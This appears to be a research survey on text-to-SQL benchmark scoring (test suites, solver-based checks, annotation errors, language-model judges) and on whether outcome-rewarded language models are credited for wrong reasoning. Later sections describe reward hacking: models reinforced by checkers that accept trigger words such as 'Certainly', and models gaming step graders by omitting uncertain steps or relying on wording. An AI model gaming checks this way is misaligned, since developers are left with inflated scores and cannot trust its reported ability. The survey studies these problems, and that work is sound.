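A *test suite* is a set of databases, and a query passes if it gives the same result as the gold query on all of them. A query that passes therefore also matches on any single database in the suite. Exact match underestimates how many queries are equivalent to the gold query, while an estimate based on matching results on one or more databases is either correct or too high.

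Dave and colleagues point out that exact match rejects a query that lists the same conditions in a different order. Spider's official metric in 2020 was more lenient because it compared the clauses of the two queries as unordered sets. It still rejected some equivalent queries, such as one that took a maximum instead of sorting. Measured against test suites, a repaired version of this metric had a false negative rate of 2.6% on average and 8.1% for the worst-affected system.

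### Building databases that expose mistakes

To build a good test suite without knowing which mistakes systems will make, Zhong and colleagues generate *neighbour queries*, each of which changes one thing in the gold query. If the gold query asks for the names of people who are at least 34 and have "Alice" in their name, its neighbours include these:

| Change to the gold query | Someone who exposes the difference |
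|---|---|
| Over 34 instead of at least 34 | An Alice aged 34 |
| At least 33 instead of at least 34 | An Alice aged 33 |
| "Bob" instead of "Alice" | A Bob aged 40 |
| No condition on the name | A Bob aged 40 |

Each neighbour has only one change because two changes can cancel out. For example, changing "at least 34" to "over 33" alters both the comparison and the number but leaves the meaning the same.

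A computer then fills databases with random values. It fills each table before any table that refers to it, so that a person's home state, for example, already appears in the table of states. It draws numbers from the range −2⁶³ to 2⁶³, where the chance of drawing 34 is about one in 18 quintillion, so it also inserts the values in the gold query and close variants of them, such as 35 for 34 and "aAlicegg" for "Alice".

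The computer builds each suite greedily. It generates one database at a time and keeps it only if it separates the gold query from a neighbour that no database in the suite has separated yet. After 1,000 attempts, the suites averaged 42 databases per question. Building them for Spider's 1,034 development questions took about a week on 16 processors.

Spider's original databases failed to separate 5% of the neighbours from the gold query, and the 1,000 random databases failed to separate less than 1%. Most of the remaining neighbours were equivalent to the gold query. For example, a group's row count is never zero, so a count above one is the same as a count other than one. One real difference that the suite missed was between selecting dogs younger than average and selecting dogs no older than average. Those two queries return different results only if some dog is exactly the average age.

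### What the original databases missed

Zhong and colleagues ran the test suites on the queries of 21 systems that had been submitted to Spider. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each system lost, compared with its score on the original databases:

| Difficulty | Average loss | Largest loss for any system |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 5.9 | 8.2 |
| Hard | 8.0 | 10.3 |
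| Extra hard | 11.0 | 17.6 |
| All questions | 6.5 | 9.0 |

These losses are shares of all questions, including those the systems got wrong on the original databases, so the share of accepted queries that are wrong is higher. If a system has 60% of its queries accepted and loses 6.5 points, then 6.5/60, or about 11%, of its accepted queries were wrong but happened to match. If it has 40% accepted on the extra-hard questions and loses 11 points, more than a quarter of those accepted queries were wrong.

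The losses also leave out mistakes in a query's numbers and names, such as 43 in place of 34. Spider's official metric ignored these values, so for a fair comparison Zhong and colleagues accepted a query if it passed the suite with the gold query's values substituted for its own.

Lucky matches hardly affected the overall ranking of the systems. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings put every pair of systems in the same order, was 0.98 between the two scores overall, but 0.82 on the extra-hard questions.

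The researchers looked for wrong queries that the suites had let through by examining 100 queries that had passed the suite but failed the official metric. All 100 were equivalent to the gold query. In hindsight, a single random database would have given the same verdicts as the full suite for all 21 systems. Much of the problem evidently arose because nobody had chosen the original data to expose mistakes, and one well-designed database can fix most of that.

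Random data, like APEL's invented databases, can also make two correct queries return different results. For example, a random basketball database can contain a game that the higher-scoring team lost, and the suite then rejects a query that finds the winner by comparing scores instead of looking up the recorded winner.

### Searching for a database on which two queries differ

A computer can work out what a database would have to contain for two queries to give different results, instead of generating databases at random in the hope of finding one. *SPOTIT* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a scoring method. Its program, SpotIt, represents the entries of a small database as unknowns and translates both queries into logical conditions on them. It then adds the condition that the two results differ and runs a *solver*, a program that looks for values meeting a set of conditions.

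For the age example, a table with one row is enough. If the age in that row is x, one query returns the row when x > 34 and the other when x ≥ 34, so the results differ only when x = 34. If no database of that size makes two queries' results differ, SpotIt tries again with more rows, up to five per table. Allowing more than three rows turned up few further differences.

The logical translation can contain errors, so SpotIt also runs both queries on the database it has found. This confirmed that the results differed in 93% to 96% of cases. SpotIt could not translate 3% to 6% of the query pairs, and it left these marked as correct, along with any pair it could not settle within ten minutes. Searches that finished usually took a few seconds.

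Klopfenstein and colleagues applied SpotIt to ten systems on the development set of BIRD. It lowered their execution accuracy by 9.8 to 13.5 points. The researchers then tested every system on the databases that SpotIt had found for the others, which raised the losses to between 10.2 and 14.3 points. The table shows the five systems that had the highest scores at first, with their ranks in brackets:

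| System | Score on BIRD's database | Score after both searches | Accepted queries that differ from the gold query |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSC-SQL, 32 billion parameters | 71.3% (1st) | 57.8% (4th) | 19% |
| GenaSQL-2 | 70.5% (2nd) | 59.1% (1st) | 16% |
| Alpha-SQL | 69.4% (3rd) | 55.0% (6th) | 21% |
| GenaSQL-1 | 69.2% (4th) | 59.0% (2nd) | 15% |
| CSC-SQL, 7 billion parameters | 69.2% (5th) | 58.0% (3rd) | 16% |

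The bottom four systems kept their ranks. The same problem appears in Spider 2.0, a newer and harder successor to Spider. On 135 of its questions, SpotIt found databases on which 16 of OmniSQL's 46 accepted queries and eight of GPT-5's 57 returned different results from the gold queries, although it could translate only 50% to 60% of the query pairs.

### When the gold query is at fault

When a model's query differs from the gold query, either one of the two is wrong or the question has more than one reading. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the larger CSC-SQL model's accepted queries that SpotIt had found to differ from the gold query. The main problem was the model's query in 26% of cases and an ambiguous question in 10%. In most of the others, the gold query was wrong.

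SpotIt had found differences between 207 of this model's 1,094 accepted queries and their gold queries. If 26% of those 207 are the model's own mistakes, it had about 54 lucky matches, or 5% of its accepted queries. The 26% comes from a sample of only 50, so the true share of lucky matches could easily be from 3% to 8%, and it could be higher if SpotIt missed some differences.

One question in the set asks for the birthday of the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal levels with "-" or "+-". The annotators' gold query tries to exclude both, but its condition amounts to "the level is not '-', or '+-'". The database software treats the loose "+-" as false, so the query mistakenly excludes only patients marked "-". The model's query correctly excludes both groups, but it got credit only because both queries happen to return 28 August 1989 on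 BIRD's data.

For example, one ambiguous question asks how many male patients were tested in certain years and met further conditions. One query counts tests and the other counts patients, but both return 2 on BIRD's data. Either could be what the questioner wanted.

When many systems' queries differ from the gold query in this way, the gold query is usually wrong. On 36 questions, all ten systems wrote queries that passed on BIRD's database but that SpotIt could distinguish from the gold query. The gold query was wrong for 31 of these questions, the question was ambiguous for three, and the systems were wrong for only two.

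### How many gold queries are wrong?

Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, looked for annotation errors directly. They gave each annotated question to an agent based on OpenAI's o3 model, which ran up to 30 rounds of test queries on the database and wrote a report. Two of the researchers independently checked every example the agent had flagged and looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same database. They also included errors an earlier audit had found.

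They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in Mini-Dev, an official selection from BIRD's development set. In Spider 2.0-Snow, a version of Spider 2.0, they found errors in 76 of the 121 questions with published gold queries (62.8%). The Spider team updated its gold queries in October 2025, after the audit, so the second figure describes the older version. Some questions have more than one kind of error:

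| Kind of error | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query doesn't fit the question's wording | 77 | 37 | Latitude and longitude in the wrong order |
| Query misuses the data | 152 | 44 | An event's budget read from one row when it is spread over several |
| Wrong background knowledge | 28 | 9 | "K-12" treated as grades 1 to 12, though it includes kindergarten |
| Ambiguous question | 78 | 18 | A diagnosis that could come from either of two tables |

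Estimates of BIRD's error rate vary widely. *ROSE* (Pei, Hou and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of 6.9% for wrong gold queries in the development set, but in its own audit about 25% of the sampled questions were flagged by at least one annotator. The earlier audit of Mini-Dev by Jin and colleagues found errors in 32%. Part of the difference is that Jin and colleagues also count ambiguous questions and misleading notes. For example, they count it as an error if a question doesn't specify whether to return a driver's name or ID number, even if the gold query follows one reasonable reading.

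### What correcting the benchmark changes

Jin and colleagues then took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set and corrected 48 of them. They changed the gold query in 41 cases, the question in 19 and the accompanying notes in 17, often more than one of these.

They also had to add data for six of the questions, because wrong queries were returning the same result as the corrected query. One of these questions asks which driver was slowest on the third lap of the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and in text order "11:00" comes before "2:00" because 1 comes before 2. The gold query sorted the times as text but still gave the right answer on the original data. The researchers corrected the query and added an invented driver with a lap of just over 11 minutes, so queries that sort the times as text now give the wrong answer.

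Of the 16 systems run on both versions of the 100 questions, 12 scored higher on the corrected version and four scored lower. CHESS rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from 7th place to a tie for 1st. MAC-SQL climbed from 14th to 5th, while OpenSearch-SQL dropped from 2nd to 11th. Systems moved five places on average.

Individual ranks are unreliable on a test this small, since each question is worth one percentage point and many systems are only a few points apart. A 19-point rise for one system is harder to attribute to chance. The original 100 questions were fairly representative of the full development set, since both ranked the systems similarly (a rank correlation of 0.85). But the rankings on the original and corrected versions of the 100 questions had a correlation of only 0.32.

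On average, the corrections turned 16.4 of a system's failures into successes and 8 of its successes into failures. For 12 of the questions that became successes for CHESS, only the gold query had changed, and in 11 of them CHESS's original query already matched the corrected one. Annotators had often forgotten to remove duplicates before counting, so CHESS lost credit when it removed them.

The SFT CodeS-15B system, by contrast, fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had made the same mistake with duplicates as the annotators, so its wrong query matched theirs. No extra test database would have caught this, because a test suite also compares each query with the annotators' gold query.

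### Correct queries that fail the check

A correct query can return a different result from the gold query. If someone asks who the oldest person is, a table with that person's name and age is a good answer, but it doesn't match a gold result that contains only the name. Zhong and colleagues suggested handling such cases by collecting several gold queries per question, as researchers collect several reference translations.

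Some evaluations relax the comparison instead. *Rethinking Decomposition* (2026) reports a strict score, which requires the same column names and numbers within 1%, and a looser one, which matches columns by their values and allows a difference of 5%. *SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit, using the same kind of F1 score that Yih and colleagues used for answers. Partial credit distinguishes a query that misses one row from one that returns nonsense, but a wrong query still gets full marks if its result happens to match.

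Language models can also judge whether a query is right. In *FLEX*, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave a model the context an expert would use and asked whether the query was an adequate answer. *FLEX* reports that earlier judges did even worse than execution accuracy, and attributes this to missing context and unclear criteria. Kim and colleagues concluded that the errors in execution accuracy come mainly from poor annotation, and that it tends to overstate performance on the hardest questions. The second finding fits the large losses that Zhong and colleagues measured on extra-hard questions.

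### How reliable are language-model judges?

Pei and colleagues tested several scoring methods against human experts. Two experts judged each query independently, and the researchers kept the 585 queries on which both agreed. The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of queries on which the method and the experts agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. For execution accuracy, p_o is 0.559 and p_e is 0.408, so κ = (0.559 − 0.408) / (1 − 0.408) ≈ 0.26.

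Pei and colleagues' own method, ROSE, uses two judges. If a query's result differs from the gold result, the first judge decides, without seeing the gold query, whether the query answers the question. If it approves, the second judge compares the query with the gold query and can overturn the approval, find an error in the gold query or call the question ambiguous. If the results match, only the second judge is used, and it checks for lucky matches and mistakes in the gold query.

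The published scores are enough to work out how many errors each method made on the 426 correct and 159 wrong queries:

| Method | Correct queries rejected | Wrong queries accepted | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Execution accuracy | 255 | 3 | 0.26 |
| FLEX with DeepSeek-R1 | 233 | 5 | 0.29 |
| FLEX with o3 | 119 | 4 | 0.57 |
| ROSE with o3, first judge only | 26 | 59 | 0.61 |
| ROSE with DeepSeek-R1 | 69 | 21 | 0.64 |
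| ROSE with o3 | 39 | 9 | 0.80 |

In this set, execution accuracy's main problem was rejecting correct queries. It accepted 174 queries, and the experts judged only three of them (about 2%) wrong. That is below the 5% estimated from SpotIt's results, though both figures come from small samples. The set seems to contain unusually many rejected queries, because execution accuracy accepted only 30% of the set, while the systems that wrote the queries usually pass on half or more of a benchmark's questions. We therefore can't assume that execution accuracy rejects 60% of correct queries elsewhere, as it did here.

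The better judges accept many correct queries that execution accuracy rejects, but they also accept more wrong ones. ROSE with o3 rejected 216 fewer correct queries than execution accuracy did, but accepted six more wrong ones. The first judge alone accepted 59 of the 159 wrong queries, so even a faulty gold query is useful evidence. A judge's errors depend heavily on the underlying model, as FLEX's results with o3 and DeepSeek-R1 show.

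Changing the scoring method can reverse a comparison between systems. On BIRD Mini-Dev, GPT-5 had an execution accuracy of 55.7%, while CSC-SQL, a model fine-tuned for the task, had 71.5%. Under ROSE, GPT-5 scored 88.9% and CSC-SQL 78.3%. Pei and colleagues argue that a model fine-tuned on BIRD's training questions learns the annotators' habits, which raises its execution accuracy. Faulty gold queries accounted for about 45% of the disagreements between the two scores, and ambiguous questions for about 10%.

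Some of GPT-5's advantage could come from the judge, because o3 is also an OpenAI model and may share its misreadings.

Changes that help a judge recognise equivalent queries can also make it accept more queries that are not equivalent. In *Taming SQL Complexity*, Zeng, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested a judge on 80 equivalent pairs of queries and 80 non-equivalent pairs. They then rewrote nested queries in a simpler form and had the model imagine a small database and work out the results of both queries on it. The share of equivalent pairs that the judge recognised rose from 61% to 95%, but the share of non-equivalent pairs that it recognised fell from 90% to 84%, which left 13 of the 80 wrongly judged equivalent.

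Showing a judge the actual results does not always help. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) examines queries in which the database calls an AI model, for example to classify the text in a column. Two runs of such a query can give different results, and on one database system only 36% of the correct queries counted as correct under execution accuracy. A judge that imagined small databases judged 78% of all the queries correctly, but only 67% when it also saw the real results.

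Some settings have no usable result to compare. *FlinkEval* (2026) covers queries on data streams, whose results keep changing while the query runs. It uses two language models to judge each query and a third to settle their disagreements. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) covers systems already in use, where nobody has written a gold query for the user's question. Its judge compares the conditions in the question with those in the SQL without running the query. This avoids lucky matches, but every error the judge makes becomes an error in the score.

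Many evaluations use a judge only to review rejected queries. In *Rethinking Decomposition*, for example, two judges can accept a query that failed the strict comparison, but they never review one that passed. This kind of review can only raise a score, and wrong queries whose results match by chance still count as correct.

### Measuring silent divergence

*ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) proposes a separate measure for lucky matches, called *silent divergence*. For each question, annotators write a plausible wrong query and state requirements for the right result, such as how to treat missing values. They also prepare a second database designed to expose mistakes. An accepted query diverges silently if its result is the same as the wrong query's, or if its result on the second database breaks one of the stated requirements.

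The full definition could measure lucky matches without relying entirely on the gold query, but most of the second databases were not ready. The published rates come from a cruder automatic test, which in practice flags almost any accepted query that is not worded like the gold query. On the simplest databases, 75 of GPT-4o's queries passed the execution check, and 69 (92%) counted as silently divergent. The other six matched the gold query's text. By this test, a query for ages over 33 would count as divergent from one for ages of at least 34. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that the high rate mainly reflects differences in wording. When they applied the full definition to four questions designed to expose trouble with missing values, they found no silent divergence.

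## Are language models trained on checked outcomes rewarded for wrong reasoning?

Language models trained on checked outcomes are often rewarded for wrong reasoning. In one training run on mathematics problems, about 30% of the solutions with right answers contained an invalid step, and all of these earned the full reward. It is less clear how much damage this does, because sound reasoning reaches right answers more often than unsound reasoning and so earns rewards more often.

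Language models trained on checked outcomes are trained in much the same way as the older parsers were. The model's written reasoning takes the place of the program, and its final answer takes the place of the denotation. A solution that reaches the right answer through a false step therefore gets the same reward as a sound one, just as the program that used race times got the same reward as the correct one.

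### Reasoning that no machine runs

The likeness is not exact, because no machine runs a written solution to a mathematics problem. A machine ran the parser's program, so even a spurious program produced the answer. The language model writes some steps and then an answer, and the answer need not come from the steps.

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a popular set of 500 mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. A related Qwen model saw only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly supplied the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then wrote out a derivation of the answer, 7. Llama 3.1-8B answered only 2.4% of the shortened problems correctly. Qwen2.5-Math-7B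 answered only 2.0% of similarly shortened problems from a benchmark newer than the Qwen models, so its training text almost certainly included many of the MATH-500 problems. The derivation of 7 may be valid, but the model may have remembered the answer.

When a model writes code or a database query, the check runs it but doesn't evaluate any reasoning the model wrote first.

### How often the check accepts faulty work

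In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) counted solutions that had a right final answer but at least one logically invalid step. They used a larger model, Qwen3-32B, to check solutions from three models that had not yet gone through the researchers' training. On a separate test with known errors, this judge found 90.8% of the flawed solutions, and 85.1% of the solutions it flagged were flawed. The researchers also read right-answer solutions themselves, 20 from each of three benchmarks, from a model that had gone through ordinary outcome training.

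For code, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) used MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. Another project had already written roughly 105 extra tests for each task, so Zhang could count the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The last row of the table repeats the SpotIt estimate for database queries.

| Work that the check accepted | Who or what judged it | Share judged faulty |
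|---|---|---|
| Mathematics solutions, three models | Qwen3-32B | 20–40% |
| AIME 2024 competition problems | People | 4 of 20 |
| AIME 2025 competition problems | People | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA-Diamond, multiple-choice questions | People | 10 of 20 |
| Python programs for MBPP | Extra tests | 15.3% |
| SQL queries for BIRD | A solver, then people for a sample of 50 | About 5% |

The highest rate comes from multiple-choice questions, where a guess has a good chance of being right. True-or-false answers caused the same problem for parsers trained on sentences about images.

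In mathematics, the final answers that earn rewards are seldom wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, reports that at least 99% of the answers that rule-based mathematics checkers accept are right. These checkers more often make the opposite mistake, rejecting between 7% and 14% of right answers because of their format. So when a flawed mathematics solution is rewarded, the error is usually in its steps.

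### Does sound reasoning win anyway?

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that rewarding answers is enough to favour sound reasoning. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning reaches the right answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and p the share of attempts that are sound. In GRPO, the group-relative method, the average credit in a large group is

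sound: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

unsound: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Whenever α is greater than β, sound reasoning gains and unsound reasoning loses.

Suppose 20% of attempts are sound, and that sound attempts succeed 90% of the time and unsound ones 30%. The average reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation σ is 0.49, so a sound attempt gets an average credit of 0.97 and an unsound one −0.24. Unsound attempts make up 57% of the rewarded solutions, but training still makes unsound reasoning less common because it fails so often.

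The argument's weakness is that β averages over every kind of unsound reasoning. A shortcut that always gives the right answer to a particular problem, as a spurious program does, gets a credit of 0.58/0.49, or about 1.2, which is more than sound reasoning gets. Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail this way when a bias from pretraining happens to lead to right answers, and that training may then reinforce the bias.

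They also tested the idea with CoT-Pass@K, a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each solution several times, and the researchers checked some of its judgments on the hardest problems by hand. On ordinary pass@k, the original 32-billion-parameter Qwen model caught up with the version trained on checked outcomes when both had many attempts. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Some of the apparent loss of coverage after training is therefore a loss of correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. The trained model's advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and another older benchmark, and it disappeared on a fifth set that contains many physics problems.

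Wen and colleagues saw the share of sound solutions among the right answers rise steadily from the first steps of training. Ding and colleagues, training a 7-billion-parameter model, saw the flawed share stay at around 30% while accuracy improved. The difference could come from the models or from the judges. Even in Wen and colleagues' run, after 180 steps the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial share of those rewarded solutions was still flawed.

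### Random errors and errors a model can learn

A simple model shows how much an unreliable check matters. Suppose it accepts a wrong solution with probability a (the false-positive rate) and rejects a correct one with probability b (the false-negative rate). If the model is correct with probability p, its expected reward is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

Group-relative training subtracts the group's average reward, which removes the constant a. The remaining factor, 1 − a − b, is how much more reward a correct solution gets than a wrong one, on average. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had a = 0 and b = 0.104, for a factor of 0.90. A language-model judge had a = 0.336 and b = 0.162, for a factor of 0.50, so correct solutions still got more reward than wrong ones, but by only half the margin an error-free checker would give. At a factor of zero,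 the reward contains no information about correctness, and below zero it favours wrong answers.

Models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error. In another experiment in the synthesis, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a factor of only 0.2. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with accurate rewards. But a Llama model collapsed at 30%. Elsewhere, reversing the rewards of only 10% of individual solutions, rather than whole groups, lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Slower learning also lowers the final score if the developer stops after a fixed number of steps.

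The formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any wrong solution. No type of wrong solution is then rewarded more than another, so the model doesn't learn to favour one. It can learn to do so if the checker always accepts solutions with some recognisable feature. Suppose the checker accepts anything that contains a certain word, and the model uses that word in 1% of its attempts. The overall error rate is tiny at first, and the factor is close to 1. But attempts with the word are always rewarded, while others are rewarded only when they are correct. Each update therefore makes the word more common, which raises the error rate.

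Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that trained a model on arithmetic problems with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing a trigger word. When the checker accepted any response containing "python", the share of problems the model solved fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under an accurate checker. When it accepted any response that opened with "Certainly", the share levelled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time did no such harm, because using it gave the model too little advantage.

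A spurious solution lies between these cases. The check accepts it every time on the same problem, so it is not random. But it is likely to teach the model a bad habit only if the same kind of solution also succeeds on other problems, as it did in Scene when the parser referred to everyone by position.

### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Zhang's experiment shows what errors of this kind do in practice. Zhang preregistered the design, fixing the main comparisons and the criteria for judging them before collecting the results. Zhang then trained a Qwen coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 MBPP tasks, using two versions of the training that differed only in the reward. One version rewarded programs that passed the original three or so tests, and the other rewarded programs that passed the extra tests. Each version had five runs of 400 steps.

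Rewards from the original tests were 8.37 percentage points higher during training than rewards from the extra tests. On 292 new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the model trained on the extra tests did only 0.20 points better. Zhang had decided in advance to tolerate a loss of less than 1.5 points, and the statistical upper limit on the loss was 0.75. The weak original tests therefore inflated the training scores without measurably harming the model.

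Part of the explanation is that the extra tests are faulty too. Zhang classified all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests, using written rules that a person approved. Only 47.6% were actually wrong. The others failed for reasons such as a mistaken extra test, an input the task did not allow, or a time limit. The share classified as wrong was 68.8% under the first set of rules and fell as Zhang found more faults in the tests. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave shares of 45.4% and 62.8%.

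Still, many wrong programs earned rewards. In about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program failed the extra tests. The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not grow over 400 steps, nor in runs of 800 steps with the other two models, although the test on one of these could have missed a moderate rise. The untrained models already made the same kinds of mistake. On the task with the most persistent errors, all 55 wrong programs differed from one another. Training seems to have kept rewarding mistakes the model already made, but not to have taught it a general way to pass weak tests.

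The faulty rewards could also be predicted before training. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. In tasks where at least one program did so, 45.9% of the rewards during training went to programs that failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% in the other tasks. This check takes little compute, and a developer could use it to decide which tests to repair first.

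This does not show that weak tests are harmless. Both versions improved by less than three points on new tasks, so there was little learning for the faulty rewards to disrupt. The models were also small and the tasks short.

### Rewards that ignore the answer

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives reason to doubt that when accurate rewards raise a model's score, they have taught it to reason better. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for accurate rewards. ("Spurious" here refers to the reward, not to a program.) A random reward that is 1 with probability γ has a = γ and b = 1 − γ, so the factor 1 − a − b is zero and the noise model predicts no learning.

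Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to *clipping*, a rule in GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with probability 0.5 can rise by 0.1, but a token with probability 0.01 can rise by only 0.002. They argue that clipping amplifies what the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math models often write their solutions as computer code without running it, and they get better results when they do. Random rewards raised the share of such solutions from 65% to over 90%. Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models often gained nothing from rewards of this kind.

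Wu and colleagues attributed the gain to memorised problems. When they tested new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training text, only accurate rewards gave a steady improvement. They also found that the Qwen model does much worse when questions are in the standard chat format. Much of its apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from getting used to that format, which returned it to the score it already had without the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared scores in several papers of this type, including that of Shao and colleagues, with official or standardised evaluations and reported discrepancies.

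Neither explanation accounts for all the results. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that the effect of clipping is too small to serve as a learning signal, and they saw gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models as well. They suggest that random rewards do less damage to an accurate model, because it produces fewer wrong solutions that could be rewarded by accident. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) reports gains with clipping switched off, though its rewards depended on the solution's format and length and were not random.

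In the most recent account, *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of an OLMo 2 model, one from the end of general pretraining and one from slightly later, when its developers had begun to train it on more selective, task-focused text. They trained both versions on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. With solutions from the earlier version, the earlier version gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With solutions from the later version, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points respectively. Both versions were accidentally rewarded for the same number of wrong solutions, so something about the later version must have made it more responsive. The problems were synthetic, so memorisation is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

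Individual runs differed widely from these averages. The later version's best run on the earlier version's solutions rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained less than half a point on average. Random rewards sometimes, but not usually, push a model towards an ability it already has. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that researchers test new training methods on several families of models and compare them with a run that uses uninformative rewards. Without that comparison, a higher score after training is weak evidence that the model learned from being told which answers were right.

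### Grading the steps

One remedy is to grade the reasoning as well as the answer. Ding and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter grader to find the first invalid step in a solution, given the problem and its correct answer. Their reward is 1 for a sound solution, 0 for a flawed solution with the correct answer, and −1 for a wrong answer.

GRPO compares each attempt with its group, so the effect of giving flawed solutions a reward of 0 changes as the model improves. If one of eight attempts is sound, two are flawed and five are wrong, the average reward is −0.5, so the flawed solutions get positive credit. Later, if five are sound, two are flawed and one is wrong, the average is 0.5 and the flawed solutions get negative credit. The researchers intended this change because, in an earlier trial, treating flawed solutions as failures from the start slowed early learning, though it led to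 a better final result.

The method raised a 32-billion-parameter model's average over six benchmarks from 51.0% to 54.8%, and training took less than 20% longer. Those scores depend only on final answers and code tests, so the grader's errors can't inflate them. The evidence that the reasoning improved is weaker. When Qwen3-32B labelled the solutions, the share labelled flawed fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, but Qwen3-32B had also labelled the grader's training examples. When people checked the solutions, the number they found flawed fell from four of 20 to two of 20 on AIME 2024 and from ten of 20 to seven of 20 on GPQA-Diamond. These differences could easily be due to chance.

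Rewarding models with step grades can also fail badly. When Ding and colleagues rewarded a model for the proportion of steps before its first error, it learned to write only the steps it was confident about and skip the rest. Gupta and Joshi describe a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 71% to 31% when its reward came from a step grader. In another study, a model lost 43% of the reward it had gained from a step grader when researchers rephrased its solutions, so a large part of the gain had come from wording.

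Whether a method succeeds seems to depend on how much reward the grader can give. In Ding and colleagues' method, the grader can only lower the reward of a solution whose answer is already right, so a persuasive solution with a wrong answer gains nothing. Another method in the synthesis, which uses the step grader only when every attempt at a problem fails, also succeeded. Replacing the answer check altogether makes the reward easier to game, because an answer check is crude but a model can't improve its result by rewording the solution.

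Step grading also requires a grader that can recognise the mistakes, which may get harder as models improve. In a separate exploratory test, Zhang asked two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, to tell correct programs from wrong ones that had passed the original MBPP tests, without running them. Each judge's score was the probability that it rated a correct program above a wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5. The judges scored 0.89 and 0.79 on programs by the small Qwen model, but only between 0.59 and 0.64 on programs by the two larger models. When a model judged its own programs, it did not score clearly lower than the other model did on the same programs.

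## Is a spurious program a case of reward hacking?

A spurious program counts as *reward hacking* under broad definitions, which cover any unintended way of earning a reward. It is less clear whether it fits the usual formal definition, because a spurious program typically earns only the same reward as the correct one. Changing the world, for example by using a new table, also exposes most spurious programs, whereas a trick aimed at the checker can keep working wherever that checker is used.

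### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two rewards. The *proxy reward* is the one used in training, and the *true reward* measures what the designers want. Let J₁(π) be the average total reward that a policy π earns under the proxy, and J₂(π) the same under the true reward. The pair of rewards is *hackable* if the available policies include two, π and π′, for which

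J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Switching from policy π to policy π′ is reward hacking if it improves the proxy and makes the real outcome worse. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the canonical definition.

A proxy reward can be incomplete without being hackable. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot whose owner values three rooms equally. If the robot earns a reward only for cleaning the attic, it scores higher by cleaning the attic alone than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would rather have two clean rooms than one. If it earns a reward for both the attic and the bedroom, it can never score higher by doing something the owner values less, even though the proxy still leaves out the kitchen.

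### The Thailand program

For the question about the last first-place finish, let the proxy reward be 1 if a program returns Thailand on the recorded table, and let the true reward be 1 if the program means what the question means:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the correct program | 1 | 1 |
| Always the program that goes by race time | 1 | 0 |
| Always the program that returns Finland | 0 | 0 |
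| The correct program half the time, the Finland program otherwise | 0.5 | 0.5 |

No two of the first three policies form a reversal. The program that goes by race time only ties with the correct program on the proxy, and a tie isn't enough for a reversal. On a single question with a sound answer key, a spurious program can't score higher than a correct one, because every correct program gets full marks.

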